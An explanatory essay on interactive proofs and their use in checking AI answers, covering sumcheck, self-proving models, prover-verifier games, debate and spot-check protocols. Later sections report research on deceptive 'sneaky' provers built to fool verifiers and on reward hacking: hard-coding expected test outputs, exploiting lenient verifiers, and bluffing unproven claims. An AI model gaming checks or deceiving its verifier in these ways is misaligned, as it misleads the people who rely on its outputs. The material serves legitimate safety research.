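Sumcheck can also test claims in logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A prover and verifier can turn the unsatisfiable formula from the LRAT example into the product of four polynomials, one for each clause:

- x or y: 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)
- x or not y: 1 − (1 − x)y
- not x or y: 1 − x(1 − y)
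- not x or not y: 1 − xy

When every variable is 0 or 1, the product is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. The sum of the product over all these assignments is therefore the number of solutions. If the prover shows that this sum is 0, it has proved that the formula has no solution, and it can prove any other count in the same way. The prime must be larger than the number of possible assignments, since otherwise a formula with 97 solutions, checked modulo 97, would appear to have none.

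Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this method around 1990. It also works for the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but with plus signs throughout. The permanent of [1 2; 3 4] is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP rule out any polynomial-time method for computing the permanent. This result applies to methods that use only arithmetic operations. A verifier limited to such methods could still check a permanent that it provably could not compute.

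### Can this player force a win?

White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. Polynomials can express this as well. Suppose White chooses x and then Black chooses y, each 0 or 1, and White wins if x is 1 or y is 0. The polynomial 1 − y + xy is 1 when White wins and 0 when Black wins.

White must win whatever Black does, so for Black's move we multiply the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which gives 1 × x = x. White needs only one good move, so for White's move we combine the values at x = 0 and x = 1 with an "or", which gives 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1. White can therefore force a win by choosing x = 1.

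The verifier checks such an expression one move at a time, much as in sumcheck, except that it combines the values at 0 and 1 by multiplication or "or" instead of adding them. Each of these operations can double the polynomial's degree, so after 30 moves a single message could need more than a billion coefficients. Alexander Shen found that the prover can keep lowering the degree by replacing x² with x, which changes nothing when x is 0 or 1 because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The verifier uses extra rounds to check each replacement.

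The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir had first proved by a more complicated method, states that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. These are the questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and coNP, along with the counting questions above. It also includes whether White can force a win, if the rules limit the game's length to some polynomial in the size of the board, because an algorithm can try every line of play while remembering only the current one.

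The verifier could not get the same guarantee by playing the game against the prover. Suppose White's claim is false, but Black has only one good reply out of ten on each of 20 turns. A verifier that chose Black's moves at random would find all 20 good replies with probability 10⁻²⁰, so it would almost always lose and might wrongly conclude that White could force a win. After the translation into polynomials, the verifier doesn't need to know how to play well, because it accepts a false claim only if it happens to pick one of a few unlucky numbers.

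Every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory could, given enough time, search every possible conversation and work out the best prover's chance of success. Gozon and Tian say informally that PSPACE covers essentially any problem anyone could dream of solving. But a problem still needs an exact specification, which many questions of human judgement lack.

### The honest prover's workload

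The theorem's protocol takes little work to verify, but the prover may have to do an infeasible amount of computation. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, whose proof took 200 terabytes, is an example. The formula for n = 7,825 has at most 7,825 variables and just under 19,000 clauses. With a prime slightly above 2⁷⁸²⁵, all the messages in a sumcheck proof of the same result would fit in less than 100 megabytes. But to compute the first message directly, the prover would have to add up the results for 2⁷⁸²⁴ assignments for each possible value of the first variable, and no one knows a feasible shortcut.

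The solver that produced the 200-terabyte proof avoided most of this work by ruling out large groups of assignments at once. That doesn't help it answer the verifier, because the verifier picks random numbers that are almost never 0 or 1, the only values the solver reasons about. In general, a solver can find the right answer and still be unable to prove it interactively, so the proof system may not be complete for any prover that can exist.

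The same problem affects much easier questions. An honest prover can need more than polynomial time to run sumcheck for general computations, as Wang (2025) notes in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*. Provers in earlier protocols needed this much time even for computations that use very little memory, according to *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper.

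Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted a weak computer to be able to give work to a strong one and check the result. One of their examples is SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report finding nothing in a recording without searching it. Repeating the search would expose this but defeat the purpose of using volunteers.

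Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers, where each layer uses the results of the one below. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions in three layers: four additions of pairs, then two, then one. The dialogue works down from the answer to the input:

1. The prover and verifier describe the results in each layer by a polynomial that has those results as its values at certain points.
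2. Each layer's polynomial is a sum over operations on the layer below, so the verifier can use sumcheck to reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the next.
3. At the bottom, the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can check for itself.

The honest prover has to add up terms only for operations that the circuit performs, so its work stays in proportion to a polynomial in the size of the original computation. For an input of length n and a circuit with S operations in d layers, the costs are:

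| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prover's time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | n × a polynomial in d and log S |
| Total length of messages | d × a polynomial in log S |

An honest prover always succeeds, and a wrong answer passes one run with probability at most 1/2, even if the cheating prover has unlimited computing power. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) calls proofs like this "doubly efficient" because the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time.

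The verifier saves most when the circuit has many operations but few layers, so that many computers could share the work at once. Multiplying two matrices with 2,048 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 17 billion operations but only 12 layers, one of multiplications and 11 of additions. If every step has to wait for the previous one, d is about as large as S and the verifier may save nothing. The circuit also needs a regular structure with a short description, because reading a full list of its connections would take the verifier too long.

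This approach works for an AI model's answer when someone already knows a feasible algorithm that would settle the question and can write it as a suitable circuit. The verifier then doesn't have to run that algorithm, but the prover does, even if the model found the answer some other way. The model also has to produce the prover's messages. Gozon and Tian point out that interactive proofs of this kind consist of polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the language that models learn from. A model could run an ordinary program to calculate the coefficients, but only if the question has a feasible proving method.

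## Can a model be trained to prove its own answers?

A model can give a correct answer and still fail to produce the messages that would convince a verifier. In 2024, Amit and colleagues proposed training Self-Proving models, which answer a question and then act as the prover in a dialogue with the verifier about that answer.

People write the verifier as ordinary code and prove by hand that it is complete and sound. Its soundness therefore covers every input and every prover, and training changes only the model. The model's ability to convince the verifier, which Amit and colleagues call its Verifiability, is an average over some distribution μ of questions:

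β = Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x], for x drawn at random from μ.

Gozon and Tian show how the two guarantees combine. The verifier accepts correct answers at most as often as the model gives them, and it accepts wrong ones with probability at most s. So β ≤ Pr[the answer is correct] + s, which rearranges to

Pr[the answer is correct] ≥ β − s.

If a verifier with a soundness error of 1% accepts 96% of a model's answers, at least 95% of all the model's answers are correct. When users start asking different questions, the verifier may accept fewer answers, but its chance of accepting any given wrong answer is still at most 1%.

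### Three ways to train the prover

In Transcript Learning, the model imitates dialogues that the verifier has accepted. Each training example contains a question, its correct answer and the full dialogue. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answer and the prover's replies, but does not teach it to predict the verifier's questions, which have to stay unpredictable.

Someone has to supply the accepted dialogues. If a feasible honest prover exists, it can generate them. Otherwise, one can sometimes work backwards from a proof to a question. For example, the certificate that a number p is prime requires the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large. But one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The factors 2² × 3 × 11 × 61 give the prime 8053. However, questions built backwards may differ from those that users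 ask.

Imitation also penalises valid proofs that differ from the example. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and the coefficients 4 and −5 prove it, but so do 15 and −19, since 15 × 252 − 19 × 198 = 18. If the training example uses 4 and −5, Transcript Learning pushes the model towards that pair even when it correctly gives 15 and −19.

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) avoids this problem. The model answers a question and goes through the dialogue with the verifier. If the verifier accepts, training makes everything the model wrote more likely. Otherwise it changes nothing. RLVF needs no example proofs, but a model that convinces the verifier once in a million attempts would need about a million attempts for each update. Amit and colleagues therefore start with Transcript Learning and switch to RLVF later.

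The remaining method adds intermediate steps to the example proofs. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, the coefficients are −11 and 13. An annotated example also includes the first few steps of calculating them. The model learns to write these steps before the coefficients, and a program removes the steps before the verifier sees the proof.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) analyse both Transcript Learning and RLVF in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference. They prove that, under certain assumptions, Transcript Learning succeeds after a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. They assume, among other things, that the quantity being maximised has no misleading local peaks, which is not true of neural networks in general.

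### The test on greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested these methods on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. They trained a small network with 6.3 million parameters from scratch to give the greatest common divisor and the two coefficients that certify it. The verifier for this problem has a soundness error of 0. The latest version of the paper gives these results for 1,000 pairs that the model had not seen:

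| Training method | Answers proved |
|---|---|
| Transcript Learning | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, 98.8% of the model's answers were correct, but it could prove only 60.3% of them. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier would accept about 603, all of them correct. It would reject the other 397 or so, of which about 385 would be correct and 12 wrong.

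The RLVF run took a month and four days on one graphics processor, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The paper's reports of the RLVF results differ slightly. In the text, Verifiability rises from 40% to 79.3%, but a figure puts the starting point at 48% and the table puts the end at 78.3%. By any of these numbers, Verifiability rose by at least 30 percentage points without the model seeing further example proofs.

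The models trained with intermediate steps learned to do more than copy out a calculation. If the examples showed only the first few steps, a model that had only learned to reproduce them could have proved its answer only when the calculation ended within those steps. The trained models proved their answers more often than that at every cutoff Amit and colleagues tried.

This task doesn't require a neural network, since Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor and the coefficients for every pair. The experiment tests the training methods on a problem where the certificate is a single short message, so it does not show that the methods would work for long interactive proofs.

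Language models that write proofs in Lean fit the same scheme as long as Lean's kernel is sound. The trained model supplies the proof, and the kernel, which people wrote, verifies it.

### Training the verifier as well

Most tasks people give language models have no specification exact enough to write a sound verifier from. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the verifier could be a neural network too, and could learn what counts as good evidence by playing against a prover. Training rewards the verifier for answering yes/no questions correctly, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct.

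The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier has to commit to a strategy first. If the prover commits first and its messages differ between true and false claims, the verifier can learn the difference and reject the false ones. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information about whether a claim is true.

If the verifier commits first, before either side sees the question, it has to prepare for the most persuasive message any prover could send. Anil and colleagues prove that the verifier's best choice in this version of the game is a sound and complete way of checking, if one exists. If both sides commit at the same time, they can also get stuck in a state where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to send anything useful.

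In one of their experiments, each image was a 10 × 10 grid containing a red or blue plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. After training, the prover pointed to the plus when the true answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

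The verifier could have been accurate during training without checking anything, by learning to recognise some habit of that particular prover. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When they used an optimiser to search directly for deceptive messages, the verifier's score fell only from 1.0 to 0.99. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always supported the correct answer, accepted every false claim.

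### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They began with a problem caused by rewarding only correct final answers. A model from the GPT-4 family trained this way became very good at grade-school mathematics, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

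Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large prover against a much smaller verifier, over several rounds:

1. The verifier learned to score solutions, using examples from earlier provers that were already marked right or wrong.
2. The prover practised on other problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned the most in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
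3. Solutions from this prover joined the examples for training the next verifier.

The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People found these later solutions harder to judge, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws that Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge.

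The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and much more often correct, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

They suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this by training a "translator" to turn a fixed solver's solutions into checkable ones. The translated solutions appeared easier to check and the system lost no accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

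The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when that fraction was a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

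### Longer dialogues and more provers

In both of these projects the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions, and compared several protocols:

| Protocol | Provers | Dialogue | Questions it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | one | one message | NP |
| Neural interactive proof | one | several rounds | PSPACE |
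| Debate | two opponents | several rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | two that cannot communicate | several rounds | NEXP |

NEXP is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it can be exponentially long. The last column describes ideal provers and verifiers, not trained networks.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the 2021 theory. Its theorem assumes that the prover never acts at random. If the prover can, the best strategies in the game may not form a valid proof system. Their version of the game scores the verifier by its performance on the worst input instead of its average performance. They prove that when the verifier commits first, the solutions of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. Such a solution is hard to find because training uses a finite sample of inputs, and good results on the sample carry over to the worst input only under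 conditions that often fail.

In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points were isomorphic. Verifiers too simple to do this alone learned to do it almost perfectly by questioning a prover. The other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the problem, which has an easy method suited to a dialogue with one prover. The verifier picks a point in one network and asks the prover for a similar point in the other.

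The second experiment was closer to practical use. A verifier based on GPT-4o-mini judged whether a Python program matched a plain-language description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs were correct, and the others each had a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. All the protocols did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two neural interactive proof protocols did best, with a gain of about 11%.

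Part of that gain came from comparison with a weak baseline, the lone verifier. The original training used only dialogues in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which made the lone verifier reject too often. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced the verifier's guesses with the true labels, the lone verifier's accuracy rose sharply, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. The new training still helped every protocol with the programs that its verifier had misjudged on all ten attempts.

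### What a trained verifier cannot guarantee

Researchers can only measure how often a trained verifier accepts wrong answers from the provers they have tried, on the inputs they have sampled. The formula Pr[correct] ≥ β − s needs a bound, s, that holds for every prover and every input, and no one knows its value. Without it, we couldn't infer how many answers were correct even if the verifier accepted all of them.

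Researchers in this field know this and defend the approach on other grounds. Anil and colleagues want a system that is more reliable than the verifier alone, even if it is not mathematically sound. They regard their tests against stronger provers as some evidence of robustness, but acknowledge that false proofs may exist and be hard to find.

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly. Their verifier has to withstand only provers of the same size and design as the helpful one, trained with similar algorithms, because those are the models whose answers people will use. They add that neither people nor models can be perfectly sound in informal subjects.

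This narrower guarantee is a reasonable aim for a known model, but it is still unproven. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with new provers trained only to deceive. In every round after the first, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps. But attackers could still defeat a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible prover of the same type.

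Hammond and Adam-Day argue that verifiers will have to learn their protocols for these methods to work on tasks that no one can specify formally. They also say that their methods do not currently guarantee safety, and warn that training a prover to mislead a verifier could make models better at manipulating people.

All three projects also relied on questions with known answers. When no one can tell which answers are right, there is nothing to train the verifier on, and people often need a verifier most for those questions. Kirchner and colleagues hope that what models learn on checkable problems will carry over to others, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

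### When training finds the verifier's flaws

Since 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become a standard way to improve reasoning models. A program checks each of the model's answers and returns a reward. The method resembles RLVF, but the program often just compares the answer with a stored solution. A user with a new question has no stored solution, so this kind of training can make a model more accurate without giving the user any way to check its answers.

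Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier is sound and its specification is right, training can only produce more correct answers with valid proofs. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, training can teach the model to produce them, even if no one intended to train a deceptive prover.

Some of the flaws are simple. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that checks computer programs using only tests the model can see. A program that stores the expected results would pass without doing the task. The paper proposes testing verifiers on many unusual inputs before training, so that people find such bugs before the model does. It also describes work by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from examples but learned shortcuts that satisfied the verifier. Presenting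 the same problems in a different form exposed the shortcuts.

This effect is usually hard to measure because no one has the correct verdict for every answer the model gives during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) solved this by using tasks for which an exact verifier exists. The researchers damaged the verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version, while the exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition of the experiment, training with one version that accepted answers too readily produced a worse model than training with the exact verifier, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. The model exploited another lenient version even more.

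*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model, whose reward rose while its answers became less correct. A correction based on audits of the verifier's decisions reversed the trend. The audits require a person or a better procedure that can tell which accepted answers are wrong.

A verifier's error rate does not determine how much harm it will do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied verifiers built to accept certain wrong answers as well as the right one. The researchers kept the overall rate of false acceptance fixed but varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Depending on the conditions, this sharing could suppress cheating or amplify it. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learned to cheat in realistic training went on to misbehave more broadly.

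Rewards can also encourage a model to claim more than it can prove. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model earned a reward for stating, without evidence, that a conclusion followed from its premises or that a program was correct, even when this was false. The honest alternative was to refute the claim, which the model could do only some of the time. Under these conditions, training could teach it to bluff. The paper contrasts this with a training method that rewards a counterexample only after Lean has checked it.

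## What can be verified when correctness depends on human judgement or outside data?

Suppose a language model drafts a contract of 1,000 clauses and answers that every clause is acceptable. No one can write an exact program that decides whether a clause is acceptable, so a verifier like Lean's kernel would have no specification to check against. A lawyer can judge one clause at a time, but the client doesn't want to pay for 1,000 judgements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses contracts as its main example and notes that misplaced commas have caused losses of millions of dollars.

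They model such a task as an ordinary program that consults an oracle, a source that anyone can question without being able to see how it reaches its answers. The oracle could be a lawyer's judgement, a database, a web search or a sensor. Here the program sends each clause to the oracle and outputs "yes" if every reply is "yes". The correct answer is defined as the program's output when the oracle itself answers every question. They assume that a prover can predict the oracle's replies well, because a language model has learned a great deal about human judgement. The verifier can't rely on those predictions and has to consult the real lawyer, so its work is measured mainly by the number of questions it asks the oracle.

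### Why one prover is not enough in general

The interactive proofs behind IP = PSPACE end with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. In the sumcheck example, the verifier could calculate g(10, 7) itself because it knew the formula for g, but it has no formula for a lawyer's judgement, so it can't check one this way.

If an oracle O accepts only the questions 0 and 1, the polynomial O(0)(1 − X) + O(1)X matches its reply to each. At X = 10 the polynomial equals 10 × O(1) − 9 × O(0), so the verifier needs both replies to evaluate it. If a question has 20 binary digits, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on all 1,048,576 replies. The verifier cannot ask the lawyer for that value, because the random point does not correspond to any clause.

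Another single-prover method would not help with the contract. Suppose the lawyer would reject only one of the 1,000 clauses, and the prover behaves as an honest prover would if the lawyer approved them all. The verifier can't detect the difference unless it asks the lawyer about the bad clause. If it asks 20 questions and the bad clause is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it has at most a 2% chance of finding it. A verifier that always accepts good contracts therefore has a soundness error of at least 98%.

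Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no proof system with short evidence can verify every computation that consults a random oracle, which gives an unrelated random reply to each question. This holds even if the verifier can exchange messages with the prover, and even if soundness is required only against provers with limited computing power. They note that researchers have built such systems for some other kinds of oracle.

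In complexity theory, a result "relativizes" if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has argued that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

### Debate between two provers

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover that is rewarded for defeating the first. The verifier, which they call the judge, no longer has to guess where an error might be, because the second prover has an incentive to point it out.

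For example, suppose a contract has eight clauses and the question is how many a lawyer would consider enforceable. The lawyer would consider clauses 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 enforceable, so the correct answer is five. One debater, Alice, claims the answer is six, and the other, Bob, disputes it.

1. Alice divides her total into 3 for clauses 1–4 and 3 for clauses 5–8. Bob disputes the second half, where the true number is 2.
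2. Alice claims 2 for clauses 5–6 and 1 for clauses 7–8. Bob disputes clauses 5–6, where the true number is 1.
3. Alice claims that clauses 5 and 6 are both enforceable. Bob disputes clause 6.
4. The lawyer reads clause 6 and finds it unenforceable, so Alice loses.

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the previous claim. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong too, so an honest Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had truthfully claimed 5, all her later claims could have been true, and Bob would have lost whichever one he disputed. A contract with a million clauses would need 20 rounds of halving but still only one question to the lawyer. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a very large number, and the judge has to test only one number.

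"AI Safety via Debate" uses the connection between debates and games to prove its general theorem. A verifier that plays Black badly can watch a strong opponent play Black instead, and then needs to know only the rules and who won. With perfect players, a debate with polynomially many turns lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with one prover cover the same class, but the proof of the debate theorem uses no polynomials, so the theorem relativizes.

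Debaters must not be able to forge the evidence that settles the dispute. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was pixels from pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, both had to name their digit in advance. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six, so the honest debater still lost about one debate in nine with six pixels.

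### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 theorem, as in IP = PSPACE, the honest side may need an infeasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that avoid this problem. If the original program takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the program, including the oracle's replies, and Bob names one step he considers wrong. The verifier repeats that step, reading only it and the earlier entries it depends on, and consults the oracle if the step was an oracle question. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. The number of questions the verifier asks the oracle stays constant however long the program is.

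*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of such a debate a judge has to read. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough: log₂ s for the position of the gate that Bob disputes, and three for its output and two inputs. For a million gates, this is 23 bits. The judge could not read much less, because any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n bits. The count does not include the effort of forming a judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is enforceable.

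Lawyers also disagree with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this by an oracle whose replies are random, as if each question went to a different person. Alice states the probability of each reply, and Bob can stop the debate at any probability he thinks is wrong. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning. Alice says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a serious flaw in one study, and Bob objects. The verifier asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

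This works efficiently only if small changes in the oracle's probabilities have a limited effect on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K, defined so that if no reply's probability changes by more than p, the probability of the final answer "yes" changes by less than K × p. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the program. K is small for a program that averages many opinions, but very large for one that checks whether an odd number of people said "yes", because changing a single reply reverses the result.

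A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants, but neither proof gives a practical number of judgements.

Under the proposal, people would also judge debates only during training. Afterwards, a user would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw. The guarantee for the verifier does not cover this use, because no one checks the disputed step and the answer's reliability depends on how well training worked.

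### The honest opponent

Soundness in a debate is weaker than soundness against every prover, because it covers any strategy Alice might use but only if Bob is honest and capable. If Bob fails to object, or objects to a correct step, the verifier accepts a false claim. The same happens if both debaters make the same mistake. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

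Debate seems to fail for some arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose N is the product of two 300-digit primes, neither debater can factor it, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √N into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false.

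Bob knows that N is composite, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor, but he doesn't know which range to dispute. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one, and Alice can then divide the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the judge let Bob win by asserting that a flaw exists somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

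Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a program that the honest debater can feasibly run. Bob can then compare Alice's steps with his own, which he cannot do for a search through every possible factor. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy for harder questions. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives a probability that each is true instead of choosing one to dispute. Alice has to find a probability that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

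In the example, Bob can give each range a 99.9% probability of being free of factors. This allows for one false statement in 1,000, which fits his knowledge that N is composite. His estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points for 999 of the ranges and badly wrong for the one that contains the factor, but Alice cannot tell which one that is. The protocol uses this idea, which cryptographers call computational indistinguishability. If Alice has no feasible way to distinguish the false statement from the true ones, she cannot exploit the fact that Bob doesn't know which one it is.

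The remedy makes some true claims harder to defend. If N were prime, a dishonest Bob could give each range a probability of 99.9%, and Alice could show only that he was off by 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An honest Alice would need another proof that N is prime, such as Pratt's certificate.

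### One prover and a spot check

Debate also requires two models of similar ability with the right incentives. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to a single prover by limiting the kind of task. The impossibility results concern computations whose output can change if a few oracle replies are wrong. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the replies are wrong.

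Suppose a model reviews 10,000 studies, and misjudging up to 1% of them would never change its conclusion. The check has three stages:

1. The prover runs the whole program and lists every oracle question with its reply. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot alter the list later without the verifier noticing.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic argument that the program, using these replies, asks these questions and reaches the stated conclusion.
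3. The verifier chooses 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, even if the program consulted the oracle ten million times. If at most 1% of the replies on the list are wrong, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is right. If more than 1% are wrong, the random sample misses all of them with probability less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A sample of 688 would reduce this to less than one in 1,000. The prover must send the fingerprint before it learns which entries the verifier will choose.

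Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. In the table, the soundness error of these versions is 2⁻ᵟ, where δ = σ. Figures marked "about" omit constant and logarithmic factors, and d is the number of levels of questions when some questions depend on earlier replies.

| Task | Sound against | Oracle questions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with no question depending on an earlier reply | every prover | about σ/ε |
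| Robust, with d levels of questions | every prover | about σd/ε |
| Robust, with any number of levels | provers with limited computing power | 2/ε |
| Any feasible program with a low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 |

The contract is not robust, because one bad clause changes the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority view of several people, may make many tasks robust, but it does not help much here. If 11 lawyers judged each of the 1,000 clauses and always agreed, six wrong replies out of 11,000 could still reverse the verdict on a clause. The program would tolerate only five wrong replies, so ε would be 5/11,000 and the spot check would need 4,400 judgements, while one lawyer could read the whole contract with 1,000.

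If the oracle O is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier can ask for its value at a random point, which the sumcheck verifier could not do. The prover commits to a polynomial G that passes through all the program's questions and a polynomial F that passes through the replies. The verifier then picks a random number u, asks the oracle about G(u), and compares the reply with F(u). If any reply in the prover's list is false, F(z) and O(G(z)) are different polynomials and agree at only a small fraction of the possible values of u, so one question almost always exposes the false list. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, the chance of missing a false list is below 1 in 10³⁰, apart from the chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

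This method does not suit human judgement because it needs a value at a random point, and a lawyer can't answer a question halfway between two clauses. Any database can be extended to a polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts would have to supply the value at the random point, which generally depends on every entry. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, along with the question of which realistic tasks are robust. Their verifier must also know the program the prover is supposed to run, even if it could not run the program itself.

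### When the verifier makes mistakes

In these protocols the human's reply defines what is correct, and an algorithm carries out the checks without error. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who checks a claim that is true or false regardless of what they think, and who may make mistakes. Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the largest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim.
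- c is the smallest probability that the person performs the check correctly.
- a is the smallest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. One check therefore catches it with probability at least c(1 − q), and misses it with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The review rejects at the first failed check. If these numbers are the same in every round, n checks give two bounds:

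Pr[a false claim is accepted] ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

Pr[a true claim is accepted] ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Both bounds fall as n grows, so extra checks guard against false claims at the expense of true ones.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person uses Freivalds' test to check claims about 20-by-20 matrices. The goal is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. They assume that the model replies adequately 99% of the time and that the person performs each check correctly more than 99% of the time. Five checks meet both targets, because the person would accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. With four checks, the person could accept up to 6.5% of false claims, and with six, accepting 90% of true claims is no longer guaranteed.

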